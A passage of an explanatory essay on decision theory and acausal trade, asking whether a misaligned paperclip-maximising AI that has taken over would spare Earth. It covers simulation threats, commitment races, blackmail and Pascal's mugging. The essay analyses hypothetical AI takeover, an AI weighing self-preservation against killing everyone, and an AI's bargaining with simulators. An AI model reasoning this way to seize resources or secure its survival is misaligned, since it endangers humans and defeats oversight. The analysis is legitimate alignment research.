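The people who would reward the AI will also learn more. Matolcsi now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up ten planets seems a small sacrifice. A million years after a happy outcome, he might see only a bad trade. He describes his promise as his present self yelling at his future self. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult would usually honour a solemn vow that cost him a hundred-millionth of his money. The reply was that we care little about so small a fraction because extra money benefits us less the more we have, whereas utilitarians settling the universe might value every planet equally.

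Another commenter urged Matolcsi to promise only that he would think the matter over carefully. He resisted because a future self with nothing at stake might reason its way out of following through. He proposed instead to go ahead if the pros and cons still looked roughly as they had in 2024 and no serious new drawback had appeared. The young AI has to estimate how many promises like this will be kept.

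### The updateless answer and its price

An updateless AI doesn't need to bind itself, because what it learns never changes its policy. If sparing Earth was the best policy according to its prior, it spares Earth even after finding out that it is in base reality.

The drawback is that the agent must keep acting on probabilities it no longer believes. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with an uncomfortable example. A predictor carries out a counterfactual mugging, and you pay on tails, as UDT recommends. A week later it asks you to pay again for the same toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the calculation still favors paying. At the stakes used earlier, each payment has an expected value of $4,950 under your prior, but after a year of weekly visits you have lost $5,200 on one toss that you know landed tails.

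An updateless agent's conduct also depends permanently on its starting prior. Ordinary agents with different priors often come to agree as they see more evidence. Updateless agents may not, because evidence determines which part of their policy applies but never changes the probabilities used to choose that policy. In the earlier trade, where the threshold was one in eight, a maximiser whose prior gives willing partners a probability of 0.3 always spares Earth, while one whose prior gives them 0.05 never does, even if both later learn the same cosmology.

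The goal of making paperclips doesn't determine the prior. Dai raises a related problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT treats the dispute between approaches such as SSA and SIA as a difference in preferences about how much to care about each possible world. Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. A maximiser could also ask how much to care about paperclips in a world that turned out not to exist.

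### A coin made of arithmetic

Fixing the prior at the moment before the agent has observed anything would at least specify a definite state of ignorance about coins and cosmology, but not about facts the agent can discover just by thinking.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what you know, when you haven't done the reasoning that would settle it. For example, you may not know whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is odd or even, although the definition of pi determines the answer. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of one.

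A predictor can use the digit as the coin in a counterfactual mugging. If the digit is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Before you calculate the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with an ordinary coin. Once you have calculated it and found it even, paying only loses you $100. To stick to the policy, you have to judge it by the beliefs you held before the calculation.

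The predictor could instead use the second decimal digit of pi. Most people know that pi begins 3.14, so they would know that the digit is even and that they are on the losing side. To treat the question as open, they would have to reason as if they didn't know something they learned in school. The hundredth digit is an intermediate case, since few people know it but any computer could find it almost instantly.

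An agent also can't avoid deciding which logical facts to use by starting from none. If it knew no logical facts, it couldn't add up expected values or work out what a policy would lead to. It has to think before it can choose a policy, and a predictor might have used anything it works out along the way in place of a coin toss.

Earth's fate could depend on a coin of this sort. Soares suspects that alignment may be too hard for any civilisation like ours. That may be largely a mathematical question, which the maximiser could settle by research, without astronomical observations. The table uses invented probabilities and the same threshold of one in eight.

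| When the maximiser fixes its policy | Its probability that willing partners exist | What happens to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| After a second, before it has thought of distant agents | None | Destroyed |
| After an hour | 0.3 | Spared |
| After a year of research suggests that alignment was too hard for everyone | 0.01 | Destroyed |

UDT doesn't determine which row is correct. If the maximiser fixes its policy after an hour and then does the research, it gives up a planet for the sake of partners who could exist only if mathematics were different.

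Dai lists this as an open problem, saying it isn't clear how to make the most obvious approach to logical updatelessness work, which is to choose a policy from a state of logical ignorance. He also lists logical counterfactuals and the question of how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about their correlations with others. An AI that emerged from training might have its code but understand little of it, which would put it closer to the human position.

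### What learning costs

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the difficulty is a permanent trade-off, not just a gap in the theory. An agent that learns a fact can use it in other tasks, and an agent that keeps the fact from affecting its choices can cooperate with versions of itself in worlds where the fact is different, but no agent can have both benefits in full.

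Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use. That decision would depend on what the agent had learned, so the predictor's offer would already be lost, and if the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent wouldn't be using the information. An agent could avoid this problem if it knew exactly where a fact would be useful. For example, if the digit of pi would only come up on a quiz show, the agent could resolve to calculate it there, give the answer and forget it.

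If a predictor rewards you only when your choice doesn't depend on some fact, you should accept if the reward is worth more than using the fact in that choice. A late digit of pi is easy to keep out of a decision, but the difficulty of alignment isn't, because the maximiser needs to understand it to design successors, judge what other civilisations are like, and tell whether its own commitments will hold.

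Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who always stake everything on the bet with the highest expected value, and who win enormously if their prior was right. Agents that keep updating are like more cautious gamblers, who survive longer, but they may lose much of what they have to others who exploit their flexibility. Soto doesn't know which type would prevail. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same high degree of updatelessness and trade from roughly the same position of ignorance. In a comment on his essay, he adds that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would coordinate less well with one another.

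### Commitment races

The coordination problem is easiest to see in the game of Chicken. You and another driver head towards each other, and each of you can swerve or keep going. The table shows the payoffs, with yours first.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| You keep going | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If you visibly throw your steering wheel out of the window, the other driver does best to swerve. You then lose nothing, whereas two cautious drivers would each lose half a point. But the other driver can do the same. If *b* is the probability that they throw out their wheel before seeing what you have done, your expected payoff is −10*b* for binding yourself and −*b* − 0.5(1 − *b*) for waiting. Binding yourself is better if *b* is below 1/19, or about 5%. If two drivers each put *b* at 2%, both will throw out their wheels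 and lose ten points.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how AIs could get into this position. The argument applies to agents that choose purely by the consequences of their acts. Such agents give way to commitments they know about, so each wants to commit first. An agent commits first, in this sense, if the other learns of its commitment while the other's own choice is still open, regardless of which of them acts earlier in time. An agent can learn of a commitment by predicting it, so even two agents too far apart for any signal to pass between them can race.

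The maximiser and the guardian of the previous section could race to commit to terms for Earth. In the first case, the maximiser would accept anything above two planets in exchange for Earth, and the guardian would give anything below five. If the maximiser studies the guardian and finds that it has bound itself to give no more than two and a half, the maximiser's best response is to accept. It would have done better to insist on four and a half before it looked. But the guardian can reason in the same way. If both bind themselves to these terms before looking, they make no deal and the maximiser takes Earth, although both would have preferred any deal between two and five planets.

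Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once. An AI that goes updateless to protect its bargains from later learning may therefore also lock in bad terms. He imagines two AIs that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

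Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, before the agent is wise enough to see the mistake. One objection is that an AI that fell for "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for many other arguments of that form and would be too inept to hurt anyone. He hopes so but wouldn't count on it. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

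Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto thinks confidence in their abilities on other problems may not carry over to coordination. As an AI learns more game theory, the AIs it has to deal with may be learning more too, so its task doesn't necessarily get easier. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races might be a serious problem, especially if acausal trade is real.

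### Staying open to new possibilities

One remedy is for an agent to keep its commitments but revise the prior behind them when it thinks of something new. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a version of Chicken with the same payoffs for swerving alone and for crashing. Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. If she would swerve on seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she loses one point. If she would keep going regardless, he swerves and she loses nothing, so she adopts that policy.

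But some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If Alice gives such drivers a prior probability of *c*, she loses 10*c* on average by always keeping going and 1 by being ready to swerve, so she should be ready to swerve if *c* is above one in ten. Suppose she hadn't thought of crazy drivers when she chose her policy. The other car now keeps going, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that the driver may be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan and risks the crash. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given that it can now conceive of crazy drivers, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. It remains updateless about everything it had already considered, because it doesn't treat the approaching car as ordinary evidence.

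A sane predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve when she sees him keep going, he keeps going. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They define a variant that refuses to reconsider whenever doing so would let others exploit it, but they prefer the exploitable version, because the variant would not swerve even if the other driver really were crazy.

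Even if an open-minded maximiser committed itself to using every planet without knowing about acausal trade, it could later decide to spare Earth once it learned of such trade. Matolcsi's essay might therefore influence even an updateless AI, by drawing its attention to a possibility it had missed. But open-mindedness can also make the AI less likely to spare Earth, since it may later think of ruthless simulators, or of better uses for its planets in trade.

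The proposal doesn't say what the revised prior should be. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the proposal's originators explained that an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for choosing one. An AI that reflects for long enough might then revise away the probabilities that protected Earth. Macé and colleagues also leave logical uncertainty aside. They note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others could predict a fixed policy more easily, and the race would then resume.

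### Agreeing in advance to limit the damage

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They keep their original demands but arrange a better outcome for when those demands clash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, each a program that can read the other's code. Slot 1 is worth 3 points to the first party and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both parties get nothing. This may happen if each assistant expects the other to give way and so insists on its own party's favourite slot.

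Each party can instead submit a program that renegotiates:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it bargains as it would have anyway.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what their original strategies would have led to.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to the original outcome.

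DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party always expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one. In a more elaborate version, the programs announce sets of acceptable outcomes. Each party can then secure at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is one point each.

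The assumptions are demanding. The parties must be able to read each other's programs exactly, and each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Each must also choose to renegotiate when doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff. A maximiser and a distant guardian can't exchange programs, so each would have to predict the other's code well enough to recognise its form.

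Even then, the guarantee gives Earth little protection. If the maximiser and the guardian can agree on any price between two and five planets, each one's least favourite efficient outcome is one in which it gains nothing from the trade. The theorem therefore guarantees them no more than they get without a deal, when the maximiser takes the planet. Renegotiation might still lead to a deal if both happened to propose the same price. But the guarantee is more useful where a clash would destroy something both sides already had.

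Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, examined how hard it is to determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. In the three settings they considered, they found efficient methods for some cases, but others are NP-hard, which means no known method solves all of them quickly.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, describes further obstacles. If agents expect conflict to harm them less, they may demand more, as people with insurance may take more risks. Others would then refuse to take part unless they could be sure that the arrangement hadn't increased anyone's demands. Developers might also forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This could block one kind of safe Pareto improvement, in which an AI takes on an extra goal so that opponents threaten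 that goal instead of what it originally cared about. If a war between AIs killed all the humans, no one could approve the new goal, so the AI could no longer adopt it.

A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. The reply was that they probably will, but that they or the humans overseeing them might first rule out the option by mistake. According to the agenda, current models have mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with plenty of context, though this is an informal impression. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs.

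## Whether acausal reasoning makes an AI exploitable

One objection to acausal reasoning is that an AI willing to give up a planet for parties it will never meet could be exploited. If friendly simulators can save Earth by offering ten planets, hostile ones could use the same method to demand a galaxy, and so could anyone who merely claimed to be running enough simulations. According to this objection, a capable AI would see the danger and ignore all distant agents, including the friendly ones.

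In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi partly accepts the objection, conceding that "outer gods" might in the long run mug the first AI to take over if it followed CDT. But he expects its makers' descendants to be the first simulators it thinks of, so Earth would get its concession before the AI made any worse bargains. This works only if the AI doesn't foresee the later muggings. If it did, it would need some way to accept the first proposal and refuse the others.

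### Threats and offers

A threat and an offer can give an agent the same incentive. Suppose one group of simulators will make ten planets' worth of paperclips if the maximiser spares Earth. A second group already has ten planets' worth of paperclips and will melt them down unless the maximiser turns one planet into staples. In both cases, the simulators end up with ten planets' worth more paperclips if the maximiser complies than if it refuses, so the comparison of *p* × *R* with *q* × *C* is the same.

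The proposals differ in where refusal leaves the agent relative to its baseline, which is what it would have had if the two parties had never dealt with each other. An agent that refuses an offer stays at its baseline. A threatener tries to change what the agent does by committing to push the agent below its baseline if it refuses, even though doing so would leave the threatener worse off. The second group gains nothing by melting paperclips and has to spend energy to do it.

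The difference between offers and threats matters once other parties can predict the agent's policy. They will make more good offers if they expect the agent to accept them, and it benefits from each one. But they will also make more threats if they expect it to give in, and each threat leaves it worse off than if the threatener had stayed away.

Soares argues that an agent following FDT or a related theory therefore refuses threats. His argument has four steps:

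1. A threatener spends resources on a threat because it expects the target to give in.
2. A threatener that understands the target can tell in advance whether it would.
3. If the target would refuse, the threat gains nothing, so the threatener doesn't make it.
4. An FDT agent treats the threatener's prediction as depending on its own decision, so it refuses and seldom faces threats.

A CDT agent treats the threatener's decision as already made, so it gives in whenever doing so is less bad for it than the punishment, unless it bound itself to refuse before the threatener studied its code.

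Soares applies the argument to a plan for influencing an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Under the plan, humans in the few worlds where they survive would run many copies of the AI and give low reward to any copy that kept the whole universe for itself. Soares replies that people who defend this plan because it might work have already failed, since to influence an FDT agent they would have to be willing to punish the copies while knowing that the punishment changed nothing.

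An agent can also deter threats without FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is his best act even by CDT's standards, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. The paperclip maximiser has no pride, but it could rewrite itself to care about refusing.

### Threateners who carry on regardless

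Some threateners may not care whether their threats work. Soares says that an AI might as well ignore someone who punishes it for no particular reason, because that person's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the AI gives in. This is right about someone who would punish the AI whatever it did, but someone who punishes only refusal, perhaps out of anger or an evolved instinct, would hold back if the AI gave in.

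Soares is less certain about that case. He thinks the AI would probably still refuse, because if it made exceptions for stubborn threateners, others would damage their own minds to become stubborn and then hide that they had done so. He calls this a fairly strong guess about the agents an AI is likely to face.

The guess can be put in numbers. Suppose *S* stubborn parties threaten the AI whatever its policy is, and *O* opportunists threaten it only if it would give in. Each demands *D* planets and destroys *H* planets' worth of paperclips if the AI refuses. Always giving in costs *D* × (*S* + *O*), while always refusing costs *H* × *S*. Refusing is the better policy if

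*O* / *S* > *H* / *D* − 1.

If each party demands one planet and would destroy five, the AI should refuse when there are more than four opportunists for every stubborn threatener. If each would destroy a million, the ratio has to be almost a million to one. One planet is a very small demand on an AI that owns a universe, and threateners who ask for little and can do a lot of damage are the hardest to refuse.

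Schwarz's main example against FDT has the same structure. You can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who predicts people's responses extremely well but sometimes makes mistakes. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, and that an FDT agent would refuse. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and the blackmailer mistakenly targets a fraction *r* of the people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs you $1, and refusing costs $1,000,000 × *r* on average. FDT by itself therefore doesn't require an agent to refuse every threat. An FDT agent refuses this one only if *r* is below one in a million. If the blackmailer makes a mistake once in a thousand cases, the agent pays, as Schwarz thinks it should.

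### Where to put the baseline

An AI that accepts offers and refuses threats must be able to tell them apart. "If the two had never dealt" could mean that the other party never existed, or that it existed but never tried to influence the AI. Suppose a civilisation that likes AIs would have made ten planets' worth of paperclips for them out of goodwill, but now decides to make paperclips only for AIs that spare their makers. An AI that refuses is no worse off than if the civilisation had never existed, but it loses the ten planets' worth of paperclips it would have received if the civilisation hadn't tried to influence it.

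Neither baseline is safe from manipulation. If the baseline is whatever the other party would have done anyway, that party could make a habit of destroying paperclips and then "offer" to stop. If the baseline is a universe without the other party, anyone who usually benefits the AI can demand something in return for continuing, and the demand will count as an offer.

Matolcsi designed his scheme to be an offer, and he has a good case that it is one for the paperclip maximiser. Nobody but the operators would have made those ten planets' worth of paperclips, so an AI that refuses ends up with no fewer real paperclips than if the operators didn't exist. The case is weaker if the operators use a physical planet where life evolved by itself. If they hadn't owned that part of the universe, the AI could have kept the planet and expanded beyond it, whereas under the scheme it gets at best a server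 to run on.

For an AI that mainly wants to survive, Matolcsi proposes different terms. If it hands power to a human-aligned successor, which may also be instructed to protect it, the operators guarantee its survival. If it only leaves humans alive and free, the operators toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off. If it harms people needlessly, its chance of survival is at most 25%.

Switching off an uncooperative AI is not obviously a threat. The simulated AI wouldn't exist without the operators, so a one-in-four chance of a long life may be better for it than never having existed. The operators also lose nothing by switching it off, whereas carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off.

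But an AI that doesn't know where it is could see things differently. Suppose there are 99 simulated AIs for every real one, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the hundred. If nobody ran simulations, it could kill everyone and be sure of surviving (assuming it had no other enemies). With the simulations, its chance of surviving if it kills everyone is

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 25% = 25.75%.

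From this AI's point of view, the operators have cut its chance of survival by about three quarters to change its behaviour. That closely resembles the plan to give an AI's copies low reward, which Soares calls a threat and Matolcsi also rejects. An AI that valued the total amount of life its copies enjoy would welcome the same simulations, because about 25 of the 99 copies would survive even if every copy misbehaved. So whether the scheme counts as a threat can depend on what the AI wants, and the operators would have to find that out before setting the terms.

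Matolcsi recognises part of this problem. He finds it plausible that a naturally miserable AI would regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to cooperate. One commenter warned that mature superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi replied that he isn't trying to fool young AIs, because every deal he offers is good for the AI receiving it.

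### A letter about termites

An EDT agent can lose money to someone who never threatens it at all. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest, accurate and greedy finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter. The letter tells her that the predictor sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

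- She has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she won't pay.

This is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If the homeowner follows EDT, she reasons that paying would be evidence that her house is sound, while refusing would be evidence of a million-dollar infestation. So she pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

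Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Someone who would pay receives the letter only if her house is sound, so her average loss is $10,000 from termites and $990 from letters. Someone who would refuse receives it only if her house is infested, and her average loss is $10,000. Paying changes which houses receive letters but doesn't make an infestation any less likely. An FDT agent refuses for this reason, and a CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. An EDT agent that considered the scheme before any letter arrived would also prefer to be someone who refuses, so it could protect itself by committing to refuse before a letter arrived.

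*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version in which a share-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. It then receives a message from a researcher who is known for honesty and has read its source code. A similar message, such as one about a rival AI approaching its galaxies, could exploit an EDT maximiser. But a civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon can't send it a message, so only parties within reach or the operators of a simulation could exploit it this way.

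### Two boxes for sale

CDT agents have a different weakness, which *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates with a seller who offers two boxes. A buyer may buy one box for $1 or buy neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so at least one contains money. The buyer must therefore think that at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. A CDT agent holds this probability fixed when it considers buying that box, and expects to gain at least 50 cents. But whichever box it buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so it loses 25 cents on average. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing.

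Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent knows that it would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

The buyer in this example can't commit himself on Monday, but a CDT agent would still take a loss even if it could rewrite its own code that day. The prediction would already have been made, so the agent would commit to buying whichever box seemed more likely to contain money. To avoid the loss, it would have to commit before Sunday to buying nothing.

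It might instead toss a coin to make itself unpredictable. But the seller could empty both boxes if she saw it do this, and anyone who has a deterministic AI's code can predict its choice. The seller doesn't have to be very accurate either. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put in $2.02 instead of $3 and still make about a cent on each sale. Few people would ever offer a CDT agent the money it misses out on in Newcomb's problem, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that others have a reason to seek out such an agent to sell to.

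### Simulated punishment

The box seller needs to meet her customer, but a distant party can put pressure on a CDT agent by simulating it. Suppose an AI that wants to survive has taken over Earth and believes that a distant civilisation is running 999 copies of it. The civilisation likes gold obelisks, wherever they are, and switches off every copy that refuses to fill its own galaxy with them. The AI is in Dr. Evil's position. It thinks it is 99.9% likely to be a copy, which would give it only a 0.1% chance of surviving if it refused, so it agrees to build the obelisks. If it is the real AI, it fills its galaxy with obelisks for a civilisation that could never have harmed it.

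The AI can't defend itself by adopting a policy of refusal, because its own causal reasoning implies that changing its code won't affect whether the civilisation runs the simulations. An FDT agent refuses when it concludes that the civilisation wouldn't have run the simulations if it had expected the agent to refuse.

This threat wouldn't work on the paperclip maximiser, which has no special interest in staying switched on. The civilisation would have to threaten paperclips outside the simulation. If the civilisation had a thousand planets' worth of paperclips and threatened to destroy them, a CDT maximiser would give up one planet whenever it thought it was more than a thousandth as likely to be a copy as to be real.

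### Pascal's mugging

An AI that acts on bare claims can be exploited without anyone running a simulation. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who has to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life, and he values each extra day as much as the last. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. That promise is worth 100 expected happy days to Pascal, compared with one for the money, so he hands over the wallet.

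The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from a blog post by Yudkowsky in which, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. An agent with a policy of refusing threats can turn that mugger away, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger makes an offer. A stranger could make the maximiser a similar offer by claiming to run its simulation and promising 10<sup>18</sup> planets in return for one. The maximiser would accept if it thought the stranger had a one in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of delivering them.

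One remedy is to cap utility. Suppose the maximiser's satisfaction from filling *n* planets with paperclips is *n* / (*n* + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If it is in base reality and has a million planets, losing one lowers its satisfaction by about 10<sup>−9</sup>. The stranger can't promise satisfaction above 1, and a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of the reward adds at most 10<sup>−16</sup> to the maximiser's expected satisfaction, so it refuses.

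The same limit makes it much more willing to accept an honest offer of ten planets. If it is in a simulation and has nothing outside it, its first ten real planets bring it about 1% of full satisfaction. That is roughly ten million times what it would lose by sparing Earth in base reality, so it spares Earth even if it thinks a rewarding simulation is only a ten-millionth as likely as base reality. (This assumes that it cares only about paperclips it makes itself. If it also counts other people's and there are already a great many, ten more planets will matter much less.)

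But an AI that is nearly satisfied has little reason to resist small demands from anyone. If it had ten billion planets, losing one would lower its satisfaction by only about 10<sup>−17</sup> of the maximum, so the stranger's 10<sup>−16</sup> chance would be enough to make it give one up.

An AI could instead ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. It would then ignore the stranger's offer too. The threshold wouldn't rule out an offer of ten planets for one that was otherwise worth accepting, because a maximiser that values every planet equally accepts such an offer only if a rewarding simulation is at least a tenth as likely as base reality. It would rule out some offers from operators who try to make up for a very small chance of success by offering more. If the AI gave their rewarding simulation a probability of one in ten million, it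 would ignore even an offer of a billion planets.

The AI must also decide how finely to divide the possibilities. If it gives friendly simulators a total probability of 10% but distinguishes a million equally likely kinds, each kind has a probability of one in ten million and falls below the threshold. To avoid dismissing them all, it would have to group the simulators that want the same thing from it.

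A third remedy is for an agent's trust to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, so that a larger promise never helps the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal comes close to this early in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning.

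The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more people's fates you would control if it were true. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take into account. Applied mechanically, either rule would stop honest operators from making up for a low probability with a larger reward. But neither rule should weaken an offer of ten planets much, because a civilisation that owns a universe could give ten as easily as one, so the larger figure is hardly less believable. The maximiser should become suspicious when a promise exceeds what the other party could plausibly own or would want to give away.

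The maximiser might also allow for errors in its own calculations. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to do this, and they discuss how much it would help him plan against later muggings. Allowing for errors would help most if they are more likely when a calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous reward. The offer of ten planets involves such a calculation only if the AI thinks the operators are very unlikely to exist.

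### Ignoring everyone

A CDT agent that is certain it is in base reality already ignores distant agents and has no reason to stop. Other agents would have to adopt a policy of ignoring them, and would then turn down every honest offer along with the dishonest ones. If the maximiser has even odds of being in a rewarding simulation, it forgoes an average of 4.5 planets each time it ignores an offer of ten planets in exchange for one.

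Never thinking about distant agents would protect an AI as well as resolutely refusing their threats does, since a threatener gains nothing from a target that doesn't consider it. But an AI that has learned from human writing has probably come across the idea of such agents, and it would have to decide to stop thinking about them before knowing what it was giving up. As in a commitment race, it might decide too early. Matolcsi kept his own promise conditional for a similar reason. He agreed that acausal trade could be frightening if nobody worked out how to handle blackmail.

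An FDT agent that could reliably tell threats from offers would have no reason to ignore both, but if it sometimes confused them, ignoring both might be the better policy. Suppose it mistook one threat in a million for an offer and gave up a galaxy of a hundred billion planets as a result. It would lose an average of 100,000 planets per threat, far more than it would gain from an honest offer of ten.

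The maximiser could avoid losses on this scale by limiting what it gives away. For example, it could refuse to give up more than one planet for any distant party, or more than a thousand in total. It would then lose one planet for each false offer it accepted. If it gained an average of 4.5 planets from each honest offer, this policy would be better than ignoring everyone as long as more than about 18% of the offers it accepted were honest. It would still have to choose which thousand offers to accept, and it knows far more about what its makers' descendants might want than about the wishes of any other distant party.
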